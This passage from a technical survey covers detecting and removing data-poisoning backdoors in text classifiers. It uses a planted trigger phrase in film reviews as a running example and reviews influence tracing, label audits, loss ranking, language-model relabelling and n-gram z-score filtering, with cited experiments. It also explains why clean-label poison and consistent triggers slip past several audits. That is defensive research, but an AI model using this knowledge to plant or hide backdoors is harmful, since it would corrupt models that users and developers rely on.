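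They also tested their method on a text attack that resembles the film-review example. They added 50 poisoned samples aimed at a particular phrase to 67,349 clean samples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a poisoning rate of 0.07%, about a seventh of the rate in the example. The model was RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model with 125 million parameters. Starting from one input on which the attack had worked, the renormalised version of TracIn ranked the 50 poisoned samples almost perfectly, while the standard estimators did poorly. The renormalised version was also nearly perfect on a backdoor in speech recognition, and found most of the poison in two attacks on images.

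This is strong evidence that tracing can work on text at very low poisoning rates, but the result depends on the neural network. In the linear classifier above, dividing by length would still rank a review that shares two ordinary words with the failed input higher than an equally long review that shares only the phrase. A network's gradients also reflect its internal representation of the text, where a learned trigger probably counts for much more than an ordinary word.

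### Fifty samples with one effect between them

Influence functions approximate the effect of removing one sample and retraining, but that effect may itself be close to zero, so a better approximation won't always help. If the defender removes one of the 50 poisoned reviews and retrains the model, the model still learns the phrase from the other 49. It still labels the failed review positive, so each of the 50 appears to have no effect when removed alone.

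Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, studied an image classifier with 50 poisoned images among its 50,000 training images. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the model's confidence in the attacker's label. In a similar dataset with 20 poisoned images, influence functions ranked only two of them among the 190 highest-scoring images. Lin and colleagues then measured the true effect of individual images by retraining the network without them, and many of the poisoned images had almost as little effect as clean ones.

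Their alternative is to measure a sample's effect in many random subsets of different sizes. In a subset with few other poisoned samples, adding one more can make the difference between a backdoor that works and one that doesn't. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each subset, pick an inclusion probability such as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and include each training sample with that probability.
2. Train a model on each subset.
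3. Record how much probability each model gives to the wrong label on the failed input.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts this probability from which samples were in the subset, and flag the samples with clearly positive coefficients.

The regression is a LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero. This suits the problem because only a few samples should be responsible for the error. The LASSO also lets the method work with fewer models than training samples. To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues add a dummy for each real sample. The dummies are randomly marked as present or absent but never used in training, so a real sample's estimated effect has to stand out from the effects estimated for dummies by chance.

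On the images with 50 poisoned samples, training every model from scratch gave 97% precision and 54% recall. Starting instead from the full model and briefly training it further on each subset made it practical to train more models, and recall rose to 87% at about the same precision. With only 20 poisoned images, the best recall was 65%, at 99% precision.

Lin and colleagues also tried the method on about a million Amazon book reviews, with a neutral sentence as the trigger. They grouped the reviews into 1,000 sources, most of which combined many users, and poisoned 11 of them. The method identified the poisoned sources with 99% precision and 97% recall. But these figures are for sources rather than individual reviews. The 11 poisoned sources contained 1,030 poisoned reviews in total, so each source gave a much stronger signal than a single review would.

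A second experiment on the same reviews was closer to finding individual attackers. It divided 307,159 users into 308 groups by the date of their first review and poisoned 15 users in two of the groups. The method first looked for suspicious groups and then for suspicious users within them. With 1,588 models, it found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms. Without the groups, it found none with the same number of models. Grouping by date would help more if an attacker had opened 50 accounts in the same week than if the accounts were spread over several years.

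The main drawback is the number of models that must be trained. Lin and colleagues set it in proportion to the number of poisoned sources, which they knew because they had planted the poison, but a real defender would have to guess how many there were. The run from scratch on 50 poisoned images required about 12,500 models at 108.5 seconds each, or nearly 16 days on one machine. The faster version trained about 18,700 models at 7.9 seconds each and would take 41 hours. With the settings of the slower run, the film-review example would need about 10,600 models, or just over a week at one minute per model.

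Once the models are trained, the defender can use them to investigate any number of failed inputs, but each investigation finds only the poison behind that failure. When Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors with 20 images each, the method attributed each error to the right set of images, with precision of at least 96% and recall between 66% and 90%. This helps the defender understand an attack, but after tracing one backdoor, the defender may still have others in the data.

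### Removing the poison and retraining

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces poison from a single misclassified image and then tests whether removing it repairs the model. The method uses EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions for neural networks, to calculate every training image's influence on the misclassified one. It then repeats the calculation after giving that image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. The poisoned images had high influence because of the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so breaking that link sharply reduces their influence, while the influence of clean images changes in no consistent direction. The method flags a training image if its influence drops sharply under nearly all of the alterations.

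They compared this with plain EK-FAC on two datasets of 50,000 training images each, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image, and the other was an imperceptible pattern across all of it. Both attacks used changed labels:

| Dataset and trigger | EK-FAC: precision / recall | Δ-Influence: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
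| CIFAR-10, pattern | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, pattern | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |

Recall is high, but most of the flagged images are clean. For the pattern on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged about 3,760 images, including all 500 poisoned ones, and so discarded 6.6% of the clean data. EK-FAC also found all 500 but discarded about a third of the clean data. After Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six tests with Δ-Influence and in three of the six with EK-FAC. The retrained models lost little accuracy. A procedure that takes less compute because it avoids full retraining worked about as well.

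The other two of the six tests used a clean-label attack on one image, and they show that recall can poorly predict whether a repair will succeed. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged reduced the attack success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues removed the other 81% instead, the attack still succeeded every time, because only a few of the poisoned images were responsible for it.

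In the same clean-label setting, starting from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image found only 8% of the poison on CIFAR-10, and the attack continued to work. On CIFAR-100, it found 84% and stopped the attack. A defender who finds one poisoned training sample therefore cannot count on influence scores to lead to the others. More misclassified inputs do help. With a patch trigger on a third image dataset, precision rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, but hardly changed between five and ten.

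All of these experiments used images. A defender could easily change the label of a text too. In the four tests with a trigger, changing the label alone found at least 97% of the poison, but with a precision of only 1% to 6%. Changing the image as well reduced the number of false alarms, and Li and colleagues did not test an equivalent for text, such as rewording the failed review.

Hammoudeh and Lowd remove poison in rounds. In each round, they discard the samples with unusually high influence on the failed input, retrain the model and measure influence again. They stop as soon as the model classifies the input correctly, so the defender doesn't need to guess how many samples to remove. The stopping rule guarantees success on that input, but not on others that contain the same trigger. The method could also remove too much, for instance if an attacker adds samples designed to provoke unnecessary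 deletions, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit beyond which a person should investigate.

### Tracing the film-review backdoor

A rare phrase makes the last part of the investigation easier than it is for images, because the ranking only has to be good enough for the defender to spot the phrase. Suppose the defender ranks the 10,050 reviews by their influence on the failed one and reads the top 40. At the 13% precision that Li and colleagues measured for one of their triggers, about five of the 40 would be poisoned. All five would contain "silver heron ledger", as does the failed review. Once the defender notices this, a text search finds the remaining 45 poisoned reviews, including any with low influence scores.

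The renormalised version of TracIn also requires a manageable amount of computation. With five checkpoints, it needs one gradient per review at each checkpoint, about 50,000 in total. This is roughly as much computation as five more training passes over the data, and the defender can reuse the gradients for other failed inputs.

These methods don't help to screen the reviews before training. Influence estimates require a trained model, and all of the methods need an input that contains the trigger, which an ordinary validation set does not supply. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose searching for attacked inputs by looking for those on which an unusual number of training samples have very high influence, but this can succeed only if the defender examines a triggered input.

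The first such input would probably come from a tester who happens to use the phrase, or from a user who notices a wrong label after the model is in use. If the attacker uses the phrase only in reviews that nobody checks, the defender has no such input to trace.

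## Checking whether labels are right: audits by people and by models from 2018

A defender can audit labels before training the final model, because the audit does not need an input on which the backdoor has already worked. Audits work best against dirty-label poison, where anyone who reads a poisoned review can see that its label is wrong.

### Reading a random sample

In the simplest audit, a person reads some of the samples at random. Success depends mainly on how many samples the auditor reads.

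Suppose the auditor reads 200 of the 10,050 reviews. Each poisoned review has a 200 in 10,050 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 50 is about

(1 − 200/10,050)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

The auditor therefore finds at least one poisoned review about 63% of the time. The auditor would need to read about 600 reviews for a 95% chance. At one minute per review, that takes ten hours, while the whole dataset would take 168 hours.

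On average, three of those 600 reviews are poisoned, but some honest reviews have wrong labels too. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, cite an estimate that under 4% of Amazon product reviews are mislabeled. At 3%, the sample would contain about 18 honest mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a popular benchmark and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. At that rate, the sample would contain more than 60 honest mistakes alongside the three poisoned reviews.

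An auditor who only corrects the 21 wrong labels leaves 47 poisoned reviews in the training set. To discover the attack, they must notice that three of the 21 reviews contain "silver heron ledger". The direction of the errors helps only a little, because all three poisoned reviews are negative texts labelled positive, but so are about nine of the honest mistakes, and a twelve-to-nine split is not unusual.

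The auditor also needs at least two poisoned reviews to see what they have in common. A sample of 600 reviews contains two or more about 81% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes a sample of about 920. Once the auditor has identified the shared phrase, a text search for it finds the rest.

Human auditors also make mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked crowd workers whether short texts were consistent with their sources. The workers' agreement with one another was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts who examined disputed cases agreed on 76% of them at first and 93% after discussion. A scathing film review is easier to label than this, but many real labelling tasks are not.

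### Comparing each sample with its neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, replaced the human reader with a vote. Their algorithm does the following for each training sample:

1. Find the k most similar samples in the training set.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that have it.
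3. If that share reaches a threshold, set somewhere between 50% and 100%, give the sample that label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

Paudice and colleagues expected the most damaging wrong labels to be on samples far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all of a sample's neighbours have the other label. They tested linear classifiers on tumour measurements, spam and handwritten digits, with 100 training samples each. An attacker who changed 20% of the labels, chosen to do as much damage as possible, multiplied the error rate by 2.8 to 6.0. With relabelling, the error rate was about the same as on clean data for tumours and spam, and only slightly higher for digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifiers slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

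These attacks were meant to lower overall accuracy and had no trigger. When an attack does use a trigger, relabelling has an advantage over discarding. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression stops adjusting a phrase's weight when the corrections y − p from all the reviews containing the phrase add up to zero. The model's average probability for those reviews then equals the share of them labelled positive.

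Suppose an audit catches 40 of the 50 poisoned reviews. If the defender discards the 40, the other ten are all labelled positive and can still raise the phrase's weight. If the defender relabels the 40 as negative, they become counterexamples to the backdoor. Only 20% of the reviews with the phrase are then labelled positive, so the model gives these reviews an average probability of about 20% of being positive. However, if the audit is often wrong, relabelling would add errors to honest reviews.

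The result of the vote depends on how the defender measures similarity. If the measure is the number of shared words, the phrase has little effect in a 234-word review, and the neighbours of a scathing review are mostly other scathing reviews. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead compared images by their features, the numbers that a neural network computes just before its final output. They discarded every image whose label differed from the most common one among its neighbours. With 5,000 neighbours, this removed 799 of 800 poisoned images and only 0.6% of the clean ones.

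The poisoned images looked correctly labelled to a person, but the attacker had altered them so that their features resembled those of another class, and the vote detected this mismatch. A clean-label review that is simply a mildly positive text has no such mismatch to detect. Peri and colleagues also trained their network only on clean data, which a defender with a suspect dataset may not be able to do.

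Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much the choice of features matters. They studied a backdoor attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the images untouched. For an attack that makes a model classify dogs as cats, they ran the same nearest-neighbour check on several sets of features. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one:

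| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without this dataset's labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on clean labels (for comparison only) | 0.995 |

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The network trained on the poisoned labels had learned to place the mislabelled images near the class the attacker had chosen, so their wrong labels matched those of nearby images and looked correct. For the same reason, a defender should compare film reviews using a general-purpose text model that has not been fine-tuned on the suspect labels.

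Good features did not always stop the attack. Dey and Islam's best audit compared the DINOv2 features of each image with the average features of each class. It completely removed a backdoor that made the model classify trucks as deer, but it also discarded 6% of the training data. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. This audit was also the first to fail when Dey and Islam let the attacker choose wrong labels with the defence in mind.

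### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues compare each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the dataset into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them, predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every sample has a prediction.
2. For each label, take all the samples that have it and average the probability that the model gives to it. This average is the label's threshold.
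3. For each sample, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. If that label differs from the one in the dataset, count the sample as a probable error.

Suppose both thresholds are 80% in the film-review example. If the model gives a dirty-label review a 95% probability of being negative, the method counts it as a negative review labelled positive. A lukewarm review with a 60% probability of being negative reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about one class than the other.

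The counts also give an estimate of the label noise. If 3,120 of the 5,050 reviews labelled positive reach a threshold, and 120 of those appear to be negative, the estimated error rate is 3.8%, or about 194 wrong labels among all 5,050. This estimate would not reveal the attack, however. If 3% of the honest labels are wrong, the 50 poisoned reviews raise the total error rate only to about 4.0%.

In the original experiments, Northcutt and colleagues made 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong. The default version of the method found 86–88% of the wrong labels, and 67–70% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. They also tried it on Amazon reviews with a logistic regression classifier. Most of the top-ranked label errors were plausible, but the classifier misread sarcasm, such as a remark in a one-star review that the world needed more generic R&B.

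Removing the flagged reviews raised the accuracy of the Amazon classifier from 86.3% to 89.8%. This test favoured confident learning, because Northcutt and colleagues had filled about a quarter of the training set with reviews the method had already flagged.

Results from 2026 vary widely with the type of error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that confident learning reached an AUROC of 0.967–0.998 on CIFAR-10 and estimated the error rate at 70–101% of its true value. The paper also proposes an audit with similar scores that needs less computation and uses only the final model. But Larson and Leach reviewed 40,000 test documents themselves and found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong, while confident learning estimated 2–6%. It flagged only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels, depending on the model, and found the fewest with the most accurate of the eleven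 models.

A likely reason is that many of the errors were consistent. For example, more than 3,000 memos in the dataset were labelled as letters, and a model trained on enough of them learns to classify similar memos as letters. Its predictions then agree with the wrong labels.

Poisoned labels are even more consistent. Confident learning assumes that wrong labels depend only on the true class, so that every negative review is equally likely to be labelled positive. In the poisoned dataset, a negative review containing "silver heron ledger" is always labelled positive, while other negative reviews rarely are. Splitting the data into four parts doesn't help, because the model that checks each poisoned review has been trained on 37 or 38 others. If the backdoor works as well on the auditing model as it did on Dai and Chen's model at this poisoning rate, more than half of the poisoned reviews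 will pass the audit.

Dey and Islam found that confident learning ranked the wrong labels better than their own audit did on two of the four pairs of classes. Yet for dogs and cats, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining with confident learning as it did with their audit. They recommend judging a defence by the retrained model instead of its detection score. Defenders can't do this unless they know the trigger, as researchers who planted the backdoor do.

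### Ranking samples by their loss

Another way to find wrong labels is to train a model briefly, calculate its loss on every training sample and discard the samples with the highest loss. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested this against a natural trigger phrase, "James Bond". They used versions of T5, an open language model, that had been trained to follow written instructions for many tasks.

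The training data came from ten datasets, half for judging sentiment and half for detecting toxic comments, with about 500 samples from each. Wan and colleagues spread 100 dirty-label samples over five of the datasets, a poisoning rate of about 2%. They then inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from 13 tasks the model had not trained on, including product reviews, hate speech and threats. The model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive or harmless, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Other phrases also worked, even the insult "this talentless actor".

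The backdoor spread well beyond the poisoned tasks. In a second experiment, on tasks with free-text answers, as few as five poisoned samples per task lowered scores on inputs containing the trigger by an average of 38.8 points.

To test the defence, Wan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs, or passes through the data, and ranked the training samples by loss. They then discarded the 6.3% with the highest loss, roughly 320 samples. This removed half of the 100 poisoned samples, but about five in six of the discarded samples were clean. After retraining on the remaining data, the model still misclassified 35.2% of the triggered texts, and its validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

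The ranking depended heavily on when they measured the loss:

| Training before measuring loss | Share of data to discard to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Two epochs | 6.3% |
| Six epochs | 53.2% |

Discarding half the data at random would remove half the poison, so the ranking after six epochs was slightly worse than chance.

The reason is the low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd found in influence estimates. A classifier's loss on a sample is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the sample's label. Before the model has learned the trigger, it might assign a 5% probability to the false "positive" label of a dirty-label review, which gives a loss of 3.0. Once it has learned to predict that label from the phrase with 98% probability, the loss falls to 0.02, lower than for many honest reviews.

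The ranking works after two epochs because the model learns the general task faster than the backdoor. At that point, the attack succeeded on only 21.4% of triggered texts, and most of the increase in its success rate came between the third and sixth epochs. Before any training, the model predicted labels poorly, so many clean samples had a high loss too. A defender can save the losses after every epoch, but the clean accuracy does not show which epoch gives the best ranking against an unknown trigger.

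Stopping training after two epochs was itself a defence. It left less of the attack than filtering did (21.4% compared with 35.2%), but validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs.

### Relabelling with a language model

A language model that has not trained on the dataset can relabel each review. It has not learned to link "silver heron ledger" with positive reviews, so 50 poisoned samples can't reinforce one another in the audit as they do in training. The defender also doesn't have to choose a training epoch.

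Nahum and colleagues tested this approach on ordinary label errors. They ran four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, with four prompts each on four datasets about factual consistency, and averaged the probabilities. The resulting predictions differed from 17.5–39.4% of the labels. Experts examined these samples and concluded that 6–21% of all labels in the datasets were wrong. Many of the disagreements were therefore model errors, but the predictions were right more often when their confidence was high. When confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels that differed from the predictions were wrong.

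Nahum and colleagues estimated that checking labels with language models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human annotation, which makes it practical to check every sample. Using the language models to correct suspicious training labels or remove the samples improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. When the language models' confidence was high, correcting labels worked better than removing samples. The four language models are now several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

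Suppose a language model flags every wrong label in the film-review dataset and 2% of the correct ones. The 544 flagged reviews are the 50 dirty-label reviews, 300 honest mistakes and 194 correctly labelled reviews. Discarding them all removes the poison with a false rejection rate of 4.9%, and most of the honest reviews lost had wrong labels anyway. The defender doesn't need to know which flagged reviews came from an attacker, because all of them are discarded. By contrast, the auditor who read 600 reviews had to recognise the attack to find the remaining poisoned reviews.

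There is less direct evidence that label audits work against poisoning. *VDC* (2023) used a multimodal language model to find images that did not match their labels, whether from an attack or an ordinary mistake. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) tested language models on motion-sensor data with deliberately changed activity labels, but included only poisoned samples. A model that flagged every sample would have had a perfect detection rate, so the experiment does not show how many clean samples such an audit would discard.

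Dey and Islam's comparison is stronger evidence for the principle, since DINOv2 had also never trained on the suspect labels, but it concerns images. Current language models can easily recognise a list of complaints in a film review, so relabelling should catch most dirty-label poison there.

This assumes that the auditing model is itself clean. If it had a backdoor with the same trigger and target label, it would approve the poisoned reviews. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoored language models that classify text. It looks for signs of a trigger in the reasons a model gives for its labels, for instance by checking whether a short rationale is still grounded in the input. An attacker who can poison one film-review dataset is unlikely to also control a separate language model, and a defender can reduce the risk further by using models from several developers.

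### When the labels are right

A perfect label audit removes none of the 50 clean-label reviews, because their labels are correct. Wan and colleagues point out that clean-label poison would still work if the defender relabeled every example from scratch.

One reply is that audits are still useful because they force the attacker to use a weaker attack that needs more samples. Wan and colleagues measured both kinds of poison, so we can test this:

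| Poisoned samples | Labels | Triggered texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wrong | 92.8% |
| 100, with half removed by loss ranking | Wrong | 35.2% |
| 100 | Correct | 55.6% |
| 200 | Correct | 71.6% |
| 400 | Correct | 77.6% |

The figures support part of the reply. With the same number of samples, the attacker did 37 percentage points worse when the labels were correct, and even 400 clean-label samples did not match 100 dirty-label ones. The gains from adding samples also shrank quickly, from 16 points for doubling 100 to 200 to only six for doubling again.

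But an attack that succeeds more than half the time is still a serious threat, because an attacker who wants one abusive message to pass a filter can try several. The clean-label attack also succeeded more often than the dirty-label attack did after loss ranking. Wan and colleagues did not test loss ranking on clean-label poison, but it might catch some. Their clean-label samples were often only marginally positive, and a model may give such a text a high loss even though its label is right.

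The handicap may also depend on the model's size. With 100 clean-label samples, a smaller version with 770 million parameters misclassified only 24.8% of triggered texts. If larger models learn more from the same poison, forcing attackers to use correct labels will protect those models less. But in the experiment with free-text answers, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant.

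These measurements date from 2023. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) proposes a stronger clean-label attack, and Kirci and Gursoy (2025) propose a method for choosing more effective samples. The 37-point gap was measured on one early attack, so it may not be a lasting advantage for defenders.

The need for more samples could still expose the attacker. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* notes that manual inspection is more likely to find poisoned samples when the poisoning rate is higher. In the data that Wan and colleagues used, 100 texts drawn at random would include about two poisoned ones at the lower rate and about seven with 400 clean-label samples. But those seven would have correct labels, so an auditor who checks only labels would pass them. To catch them, the auditor would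 have to notice that seven of the 100 texts mention James Bond and find this suspicious.

In the film-review example, an attacker who added 200 reviews instead of 50 to compensate for using correct labels would leave 200 uses of "silver heron ledger", all labelled positive. A program that counts phrases can find that pattern, which a label audit does not check for.

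## Counting which phrases go with which labels: n-gram monitoring from 2020

A defender can look for phrases such as "silver heron ledger" by training a simple classifier and listing the phrases with the largest weights, or by counting how often each phrase occurs with each label.

### Watching the weights of a linear classifier

To monitor weights, a defender trains a linear classifier on the counts of every one-, two- and three-word sequence in the reviews, perhaps ignoring those found in fewer than five reviews. The defender then sorts the sequences by weight and reads the top of the list. SpamBayes already produced such a list for single words.

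Wan and colleagues use the same kind of classifier to work out what moves a trigger phrase's weight. For a text labelled positive, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to that weight is

∂L/∂w = −x / (1 + e^score)

Here x is the number of times the phrase occurs in the text. Since 1/(1 + e^score) equals 1 − p, each training step applies the usual correction for a positive label, multiplied by x. The weight changes most when a text repeats the phrase and its other words are typical of a negative review, so a defender can look for both signs. One of the paper's sample texts mentions James Bond three times in a single sentence.

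Classifiers of this kind usually have a penalty on large weights (regularisation), which adds (λ/2)·w² to the loss for each weight w. Training ends when the corrections balance the penalty:

λ·w = Σ x·(y − p)

The sum runs over the reviews that contain the phrase. No correction y − p can exceed 1, so a phrase that occurs once in each of five reviews has a weight of at most 5/λ, even if all five reviews have the same label. For a word that occurs once in each of 600 reviews, the limit is 600/λ.

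Overlapping n-grams also split the weight between them. "Silver heron", "heron ledger" and "silver heron ledger" occur in exactly the same 50 reviews, so they receive the same corrections and end up with the same weight. Together they can outweigh a paragraph of complaints, but each one stands out less in the list. With λ = 1 and dirty-label poison, a single n-gram would have a weight of 5.1, while these three have 2.0 each.

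The table shows the formula's weights for the film-review example, assuming that the rest of the review gives a probability of 0.05 for dirty-label poison, 0.5 for reviews with "bad", and 0.7 for both clean-label poison and the honest word. It leaves out the separate weights of "silver", "heron" and "ledger".

| N-gram | Reviews | Weight if λ = 1 | Weight if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "silver heron ledger", dirty-label | 50 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
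| "silver heron ledger", clean-label | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "bad", in 80% negative reviews | 600 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| An honest word, in positive reviews only | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The heavier penalty removes most of the weight from the word that five satisfied reviewers happened to use, but barely affects "bad". A clean-label trigger looks much like that word under the lighter penalty. The heavier penalty makes the trigger stand out from it, though the trigger ranks far below "bad".

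Comparing the list with the one from the previous training run helps distinguish the trigger from ordinary words. The weight of "bad" will be about the same in both runs, while the trigger's weight jumps from zero. Adding the poison slowly would not hide the jump, because the first ten dirty-label reviews would raise the weight to 1.5 if λ = 1. But the comparison fails if the poison was already in the earlier data. Harmless new phrases, such as the title of a popular new film, also jump from zero.

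### Keyword scores from a neural network

A neural network has no single weight for each phrase, but a defender can measure how much each word affects the network. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, did this for the kind of model they had attacked the year before. An LSTM summarises the words it has processed so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. After training an LSTM on the suspect data, the defender does the following:

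1. Score each word in each training text. The score is the largest change in the hidden state when the network processes the word, plus the largest change in the final hidden state when the word is missing.
2. Keep the five words with the highest scores as the text's keywords.
3. For each combination of keyword and label, record the number of texts N and the average score.
4. Rank the combinations by average score × log₁₀ N × log₁₀(s/N), where s is a constant that depends on the size of the dataset.
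5. Discard every text that has the top-ranked word among its keywords, and retrain.

The logarithms stop very rare and very common words from dominating the ranking. A keyword from a single text scores zero, and with Chen and Dai's settings the product of the two logarithms is largest for a keyword from a tenth of the texts. In a dataset of 10,050 reviews, the product is 7.3 for a keyword from 50 reviews and 8.9 for one from 480. Frequency therefore gives a word like "bad" only a small advantage, and the ranking depends mostly on the average score.

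Chen and Dai tested the method on four datasets with six trigger sentences each, such as "time flies like an arrow". The poisoning rate was 2–4%, and the attacks succeeded at least 92.6% of the time. The method removed 92–100% of the poisoned texts (recall), and at least 90% of the texts it removed were poisoned (precision). After retraining, the attacks succeeded on 10–15% of triggered IMDb reviews, about the rate at which a clean model makes mistakes, and on at most 12% of triggered texts in the other datasets. Scoring pairs of adjacent words instead of single words raised the lowest precision to 98% but reduced the lowest recall to 83%.

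Even on the four clean datasets, the method discarded 0.9–6.9% of the texts when scoring single words, and the retrained models lost 0.2–3.1 percentage points of accuracy. It also removes the texts for only one keyword, because Chen and Dai assume that the attacker plants a single backdoor. Because the scores come from a network that has learned the trigger, a weak backdoor's trigger words may not rank among a review's five highest-scoring words.

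### Counting labels with the z-score

A defender can also count labels without training any model. The usual formula comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, who were studying accidental shortcuts in datasets. They consider an idealised language task in which no single word gives any information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not call a review positive just because it contains that word. To measure how far a word departs from this ideal, they calculate

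z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the expected share if word and label are unrelated. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation in n occurrences. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to an equal share for each label. Defences against poisoning set p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset and count each word or phrase once per text.

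Gardner and colleagues applied the formula to a natural language inference dataset with a vocabulary of 28,000 words. They set the threshold at about z = 5, which allows a 1% chance of a false alarm across the whole vocabulary. A very large number of benign words exceeded it. The two highest-scoring words for the label "neutral" were "for" and "to", which occur so often that even a slight imbalance is statistically significant.

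Such imbalances also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. On a second dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points.

In the poisoned film-review dataset, 50.25% of the labels are positive. The z-score of "silver heron ledger" is therefore

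(1 − 0.5025) / √(0.5025 × 0.4975 / 50) ≈ 7.0

Suppose "bad" occurs in 600 reviews, 480 of them negative. The table compares the two with a very common word that leans slightly positive and a phrase that five satisfied reviewers happened to use:

| N-gram | Reviews | Share with its main label | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 600 | 80% | 14.8 |
| A very common word | 8,000 | 55% | 8.5 |
| "silver heron ledger" | 50 | 100% | 7.0 |
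| A phrase used by five satisfied reviewers | 5 | 100% | 2.2 |

The trigger's association with the positive label is clearly not due to chance. If the labels of the 50 reviews containing it were random, they would all agree about once in 560 trillion datasets. But ordinary words such as "bad" are also really associated with a label, and they occur in many more reviews, so a ranking by z-score puts them first. The z-score of a phrase that always has the same label grows only with the square root of the number of reviews containing it, so the phrase would have to occur in about 220 reviews to match "bad". Even if an attacker added 200 clean-label reviews, the trigger would score only 13.9, while "bad" would score 15.2 in that dataset.

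The main strength of counting is that it requires neither a trained deep model nor an input on which the backdoor has already worked, and an ordinary computer can count the n-grams in 10,050 reviews in less than a minute. Counting also works on clean-label poison, as long as the phrase is in the text. The formula uses only the phrase and the label, so the 50 reviews give a z-score of 7.0 whether they are scathing or mildly favourable. In the linear classifier, by contrast, the clean-label version had at most half the weight of the dirty-label one.

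### Discarding samples by z-score

A 2023 paper by He and colleagues treats triggers as spurious correlations and uses the z-score as a filter. They tested it on four datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), OLID (offensive posts), AG News (news topics) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The training sets ranged from about 12,000 to about 108,000 samples. They poisoned 20% of the samples in each set, changed their labels to the target label, and fine-tuned BERT.

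The triggers were of three kinds: inserted rare tokens such as "cf" and "mb", an inserted fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie", and an unusual sentence structure produced by a program that paraphrased the text.

Z-Token, the simplest version of the filter, calculates a z-score for each pair of word and label. It discards samples that contain a word with an extreme score and have the label associated with that word. On rare-token poison, it missed 0.0% of the poisoned samples in all four datasets and discarded between 0% and 3.6% of the clean ones. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, it also missed none of the poisoned samples, but on SST-2 it discarded 24.6% of the clean ones. That trigger was "I watched this movie", so the filter probably discarded clean reviews that contain common words such as "movie".

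Z-Tree applies the same calculation to grammatical structures, and Z-Seq runs Z-Tree first and then Z-Token. The table gives the results for Z-Seq. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data gives the target label for the same triggered texts:

| Dataset and trigger | Poison missed | Clean samples discarded | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Clean model |
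|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare tokens | 0.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2, sentence | 0.0% | 25.3% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2, syntactic | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID, rare tokens | 0.0% | 15.5% | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| OLID, sentence | 0.0% | 29.1% | 100.0% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
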